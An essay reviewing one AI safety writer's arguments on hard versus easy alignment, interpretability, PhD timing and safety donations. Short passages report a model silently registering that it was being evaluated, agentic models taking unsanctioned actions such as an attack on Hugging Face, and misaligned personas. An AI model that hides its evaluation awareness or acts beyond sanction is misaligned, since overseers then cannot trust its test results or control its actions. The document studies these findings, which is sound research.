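Some researchers respond to the difficulty by working as if alignment is easy, since everyone is doomed if it isn't. Card players call this playing to your outs. A player who can win only if the next card is an ace should play as though it will be.

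*continue working on hard alignment don't give up* argues against giving up on hard alignment. The post seems to be Leake's, because the author has a plan for hard alignment and a commenter who wants something better than QACI expects the author to find that annoying. "Hard" alignment is the problem as MIRI sees it, where powerful AIs by default pursue things nobody cares about and destroy everything else. In "easy" alignment, at least one of MIRI's assumptions is wrong, and saving the world is easier or more likely to happen by default. The author would multiply the probability of each case by the value people can get in it, then work on the case with the larger product.

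The value of the work is how much it improves the outcome, not how good the outcome would be anyway. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that alignment is hard. A year of work on the hard version raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point if alignment is hard, and a year on the easy version raises it by 2 points if alignment is easy. The hard version is then worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points and the easy version 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the researcher should work on the hard version. If the chance that alignment is hard is below two thirds, the researcher should work on the easy version instead.

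One commenter thought that work on the easy version teaches people something about the hard one, though not nearly enough to solve it. If it adds 0.2 points when alignment is hard, its value rises to 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is higher than the value of work on the hard version. The result also depends on the 1 point that work on the hard version adds. Someone who thinks theory is hopeless would put that number near zero and work on the easy version, however likely it is that alignment is hard. Leake considered the plan workable enough to continue, but the calculation can't establish that it is.

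### What researchers have learned from language models

Another commenter under the same post thought the world already looked like the easy case, citing a method that uses human feedback in the first stage of a model's training. Models trained this way were better at following a style guide for code and at withholding personal information. Someone replied that nobody had direct evidence of what would happen when developers turned such models into agents using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions.

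That distinction between predictors and agents has held up well. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* considers the fear that a model trained purely to predict text would become an agent with its own goals. Models have grown much larger without this happening, and the piece puts the probability of that danger at 1–5 per cent, down from 5–10 per cent. The main problem of this kind in practice has been "misaligned personas", in which a model takes on a character with bad aims. The unsanctioned actions of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, came from models that could act in the world. Leake's premises look too pessimistic about predictors, but the evidence is much less reassuring about agents.

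Interpretability has taken longer to produce useful results than O O's comment suggested. One popular tool was the sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each matches a concept. Developers often reported that their autoencoders preserved more than 90 per cent of a model's performance, but they usually measured this against a model with its internal activity wiped out. Suppose the original model has a prediction error of 2, the wiped one 13, and the one with the autoencoder inserted 3. The autoencoder recovers 10 of the 11 lost points, or 91 per cent, yet the model is still much worse than the original. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that inserting an autoencoder usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

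According to *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, maps of models' concepts generally worked no better than simpler methods for practical tasks such as lie detection. Researchers gave up on finding one technique that would explain everything, and the field has become exciting again with a wider mix of tools.

One of these is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into a paragraph of English and then back. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a post on a personal blog, reports that on 26 per cent of problems in a coding test, the method showed Claude registering that it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Claude mentioned this far less often in its answers. This matters to anyone who judges a model by its behaviour in tests, and nobody could have learned it from theory alone.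 Anthropic acknowledges that the method has structural problems. Bushnaq's warning about sparse autoencoders probably applies too, since a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the explanation is real.

### What theorists have produced

Progress in agent foundations, the theoretical field in which Leake works, is harder to see. *The Plan* (2025) describes a strategy that had changed little in several years. Under this strategy, researchers would first clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction so that interpretability works reliably, then search an AI's concepts for a good goal and point the AI at it. This is close to the suggestion Leake rejected, and it requires a capable AI to examine. So even some researchers who put theory first don't expect to solve alignment without advanced models.

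*Natural Latents*, also from 2025, was about whether concepts carry over between minds. The definition has two versions, and the stricter one gives much clearer guarantees. The researchers believed they had proved that whenever a concept of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. A result behind the proof turned out to be invalid, and a later proof of a related inequality was only a step towards rescuing it. Leake and Persson's mathematics for QACI also stops at a definition of the goal.

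By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, often with proofs a computer could check. This probably helps with some of the work. Computer checking could catch errors early, like the invalid step in the natural latents work, and the counterfactual researchers in QACI may need proofs that their computations are safe. AI could also search for cases in which a proposed goal recommends something terrible.

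A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the definitions. If the formula for "what this person wants" picks out something else, even a flawless proof will be about the wrong thing, and a person still has to notice the mistake. Leake allowed that current AIs might help design a formal goal, though she wanted people to try it by hand first. AI's strength in mathematics makes her programme more practical than it was in 2024, but it probably helps less with choosing the definitions, which she considered the neglected part.

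## How to spend scarce time and money on AI safety

Leake believes powerful AI may arrive within a few years. If so, people who want to help have to decide whether they have time to train first and whether a modest sum of money can do any good. Leake gave blunt advice on both questions.

### Whether to take a PhD first

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue that a PhD is usually the best training for a "research lead", someone who can generate research ideas and pick out the good ones. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor often senses at once whether it is promising, so a student can get useful feedback every week. Becoming a research lead typically takes about five years. They concede that this looks unattractive if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution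 did, is likely within five years. If it is ten years away, they say, about five years of useful work would remain.

Leake objected in a comment that people confuse transformative AI (TAI) "within" ten years with TAI "in approximately" ten years. Someone who gives even odds that it arrives within ten years has to allow for it arriving in year one as well as year nine. Leake described this as a ten-year half-life for surviving worlds. She thought people should start research as soon as possible, depending on how they spread the probability over the years.

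Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Leake that a half-life is shorter than the mean, that transformative AI need not mean doom, and that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. He argued that if a PhD made someone's research three times as good, it could still be the better choice even if it halved the time they had for research. He found a factor of three plausible because research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects produce most of the value. Ngo didn't favour PhDs that contribute nothing directly to alignment, but he thought Leake's argument against them was bad.

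Suppose the risk of TAI arriving is the same every year, with a half-life of ten years, and that research is worthless afterwards. The mean time left is 10 / ln 2, or 14.4 years, so someone who starts now can expect 14.4 years of research. The chance that TAI hasn't arrived after t years is 2^(−t/10), so someone who waits five years has a 71 per cent chance of starting before it arrives. If they do, they can still expect 14.4 years of research, because the yearly risk hasn't changed. Their expected total is 0.71 × 14.4 = 10.2 years, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes their research more than 1.41 times as good.

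If TAI arrives at exactly year ten, the same person chooses between ten years of research and five, so the PhD has to double the quality of their work to make up for the lost time. Correcting the mistake that Leake pointed out therefore makes the PhD look better. Some people who wait will never do any research, but others will have decades. Capping everyone's career at forty years from now raises the required factor only to 1.45.

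Other assumptions help Leake more:

| When TAI arrives | Expected research years, starting now | Starting after five years | Quality factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, half-life of 10 years | 14.4 | 10.2 | 1.41 |
| Yearly risk rises steadily from zero, even odds by year 10 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Exactly year 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Constant risk, half-life of 3 years | 4.3 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
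| Certain by year 10, every moment equally likely | 5 | 1.25 | 4 |

With Ngo's factor of three, the PhD is the better choice in the first three cases and the worse one in the last two. Rising risk makes the PhD less worthwhile even though the student is more likely to finish it (84 per cent against 71), because less time remains afterwards. Leake is clearly right in the last row, which treats "within ten years" as a guarantee, but her own example was a half-life.

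The table also treats a year of research as equally valuable whenever it happens. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), by an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar calculation using a public forecast and finds that a six-year delay would have to slightly more than double a person's impact to be worthwhile. A commenter replied that early work is worth more, because each newcomer adds proportionally less as the field grows, and because some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people can't do in one year what ten people do in ten. The commenter estimated that doing a year of field-building work one year earlier makes it 10 to 20 per cent more valuable. If the same holds for research, the factor needed under a ten-year half-life rises from 1.41 to 2.3 at 10 per cent and to 3.5 at 20 per cent, so Leake's conclusion would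 hold if the premium on early work were large enough.

The adviser answered that some effects make later work more valuable. Researchers who work shortly before TAI will have a better idea of what it looks like, and a growing field full of beginners needs more people to direct them. Leaving a PhD if forecast timelines shorten is also easier than entering one if they lengthen.

Stephen McAleese thought that even Gleave and his co-authors had overstated the time lost to a PhD, since PhD students spend most of their time on research and can choose to do it on AI safety. In the constant-risk case, the PhD takes 4.2 expected years. If half of that time produces safety research of ordinary quality, the later work has to be only 1.21 times as good to make up for the other half. This depends on the department, though. Gleave and colleagues warn that a PhD does little to teach students to judge whether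 a result matters for safety. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* adds that many academics first ask whether an idea would make a popular paper.

Nobody in the exchange measured how much a PhD improves someone's research. A threefold gain over a beginner also wouldn't be enough, because the right comparison is with someone who spends the same five years working and improving. Ngo showed that Leake's argument was incomplete, but his own depends on a number he more or less guessed.

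Some forecasters' timelines have since become shorter than the ten years they were discussing. In December 2024, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola, 2024) gave even odds of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within three years. In February 2026 Nikola moved the date to the end of 2029, after 2025 brought slightly less progress than expected. Someone who began a five-year PhD on the day of the first forecast would finish at about the new date. For someone starting in February 2026, a PhD could still be worth it, but only if it made their later work about 2.4 times as valuable, assuming a constant risk with that median.

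### Whether researchers should fund themselves

In a shortform post copied from Discord, Leake considered how to donate $5,000 to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Leake thought that anyone doing even a bit of alignment research should probably spend the money on themselves. Other people with a "gears-level model" of AI, a detailed understanding of how its parts work together, should choose an alignment organisation directly. Funders are so short of staff that making this choice oneself is also a contribution. Leake expected people without such an understanding to struggle to judge either the organisations or the regranters, who pass on other people's donations to projects they select.

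One commenter agreed that people should think for themselves, but wrote that counting money spent on oneself as a donation would be an "apalling norm". The commenter argued that AI safety funding already had too many unmanaged conflicts of interest, and that giving to one's own social circle could easily do more harm than good. They were glad that others funded AI safety, but would keep giving more than 10 per cent of their income to GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health.

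Leake said only that the money was better spent this way, not that it was a donation. A researcher who needs a better computer can buy one without claiming to have given anything to charity. But if they have promised to give away a tenth of their income and count the computer towards that promise, they are treating it as a donation. They are also a poor judge of whether their own research deserves the money.

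Another commenter suggested, as a better test, that people who take a lower salary for a job that others will fund for its impact should count the difference as similar to a donation. This removes much of the conflict of interest, because somebody else has decided that the work is worth paying for. In a further reply, someone doubted that this applied to safety researchers at AI companies, given how much they earn.

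### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Leake gave an example of regranters doing "massive harm": the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, "supposedly" for a seat on its board, when the money was "critically useful". Open Philanthropy (2017) confirms the amount, paid over three years, and the purpose. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, but also thought general support for OpenAI was probably good in itself.

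It is less clear whether the money was critical. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million a year equalled nearly a third of that year's spending. But Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had significant other funding. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had reviewed messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky saw practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. More probably, it would have had to raise money before 2019, or its other backers would have given more.

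Someone replied that frontier research is a matter of luck, like paying $1 million per draw from an urn where 1 per cent of the balls are winners. With those made-up numbers, the $30 million grant would give OpenAI a 26 per cent chance of a win if it had no other money. If it could already afford 300 draws, the grant would add only 1.3 percentage points. The first participant disliked the analogy because, in their experience, investors also pay for smaller milestones. So the grant probably sped OpenAI up somewhat, but the evidence doesn't show that it did so "critically".

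The board seat did turn out badly. Karnofsky gave it up, citing a potential conflict because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped launch Anthropic. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Defenders of the grant point out that prediction market prices had briefly suggested he might stay out, so the plan was not obviously hopeless.

The grant also drew criticism at the time. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman thought OpenAI's main gain was the approval of a respected safety funder, and that the money was almost nominal. If so, Leake is right that the grant did harm but wrong about how.

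The grant is at least as good evidence for Leake's critic as for Leake. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was then engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Everyone involved had the technical knowledge Leake wanted donors to have, or had access to it, but they were still giving to their own social circle.

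### Donations that make things worse

In *If I have some money, whom should I donate it to*, someone asked how to reduce P(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Leake answered that the hard part was telling donations that lower P(doom) from donations that raise it, rather than telling very good donations from slightly good ones. The questioner agreed, noting that even honest alignment researchers might publish something that made OpenAI more confident about pressing ahead, and concluded, "now i really don't know what to do".

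The other answers in the thread support Leake's view. One person recommended MIRI because it at least wouldn't make matters worse, but another replied that clumsy public messaging could. TsviBT advised against funding alignment research because outsiders can't tell promising work from well-publicized work. Someone else was excited about CLTR, a British policy group, but admitted to relying on other people's opinions. A person who had looked at one of CLTR's reports thought the report would have been harmful if it had been less vague.

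Suppose a donor thinks a grant has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one unit and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by one. The expected benefit is 0.2 units. If the donor could find out beforehand which would happen, and withhold the money in the bad case, the expected benefit would be 0.6 units, three times as much. Leake's advice to think before giving is therefore worth a lot when it is this unclear whether a grant would help or harm, provided that thinking can settle the question.

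Another participant did attempt an estimate, starting from a model in which one extra safety researcher lowers P(doom) by 49 in a million. If that takes the researcher one year at a salary of $80,000, then $5,000 lowers P(doom) by about 3 in a million. If it takes forty years at $800,000 a year, the same $5,000 has an effect 400 times smaller, and both figures assume that the researcher helps.

Leake was more confident about campaigns to slow AI down. In a comment on another person's post, probably written after 2024, she wrote that donating to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, does more good per dollar than buying Nvidia shares. She said this was true even for a completely selfish person.

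The selfish version of the argument is hard to believe. Suppose someone would pay $5,000 to avoid a 1-in-2,000 chance of death, which values their life at $10 million. For them to justify a $5,000 donation, it would have to lower P(doom) by 1 in 2,000, about 160 times the optimistic estimate of 3 in a million for a safety researcher. Leake thinks the future holds either death or utopia, so savings may soon be worthless, but a selfish person can still spend the money on themselves now. An altruist has a much better case, because lowering the risk to eight billion people by 3 in a million saves about 24,000 lives in expectation.

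An altruist could also buy the shares and donate later. In a follow-up, Leake still stood by the comparison, but admitted that her view of how much money such groups could use was "not a very informed take". Someone who bought Nvidia shares when ChatGPT came out could have given about eight times as much by waiting two years. Nobody could count on that return, and money that arrives after transformative AI is useless, but giving early has to be much more valuable than giving later to beat returns like those.

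Others doubt that campaigners should seek a pause. In the discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee, 2024), Marcus Abramovitch argued that most regulation slows AI down anyway, and that rules such as mandatory safety testing or a chip registry bring additional benefits that a pause alone doesn't. He also thought a meaningful pause was extremely unlikely. Leake had partly allowed for this by preferring "something better" than PauseAI if anyone made it.

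### Why grantmakers are scarce

Leake thought regranting was understaffed because it takes technical knowledge, and people with that knowledge realise they could help more by doing research. She knew of at least one person who had left regranting for this reason.

She was right about the shortage, which has become more serious as the money has grown. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has 70 staff, donated $400 million in 2025 and was expected to donate $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy expected to go from $60 million to $350 million with 13 staff, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million with two. The expected amounts come to about $14 million per employee at Coefficient Giving, $27 million at Longview and $125 million at the OpenAI Foundation. One way for a small staff to spend more is to make larger grants. Manifund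 (2026), a funding platform, counted 189 grants listed by Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 in part of 2026, averaging $3.2 million.

Her explanation is only partly right. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years, but most of that money has to go through a tiny number of advisers. The blogger Scott Alexander wondered why charities didn't hire some of the many bright young people who want such jobs. The answer, he recalled in a May 2026 comment, was that grantmakers need to be fairly senior, with perhaps six or more years' work experience.

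The job also involves more than judging research. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* mentions introducing potential collaborators, helping grantees recruit and building relationships with other funders. People with those skills and experience have plenty of other options, including alignment research. Meanwhile, employers turn away most applicants. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, hires about 2 per cent of applicants for its operations jobs.

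With this much money waiting, another $5,000 for mainstream research matters less than it did when Leake wrote. Some donors now argue that research charities have plenty of money but lobbying groups still don't, which makes Leake's preference for campaigners more plausible. In *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025), Ngo doesn't want to encourage anyone with less than a few million dollars to donate.
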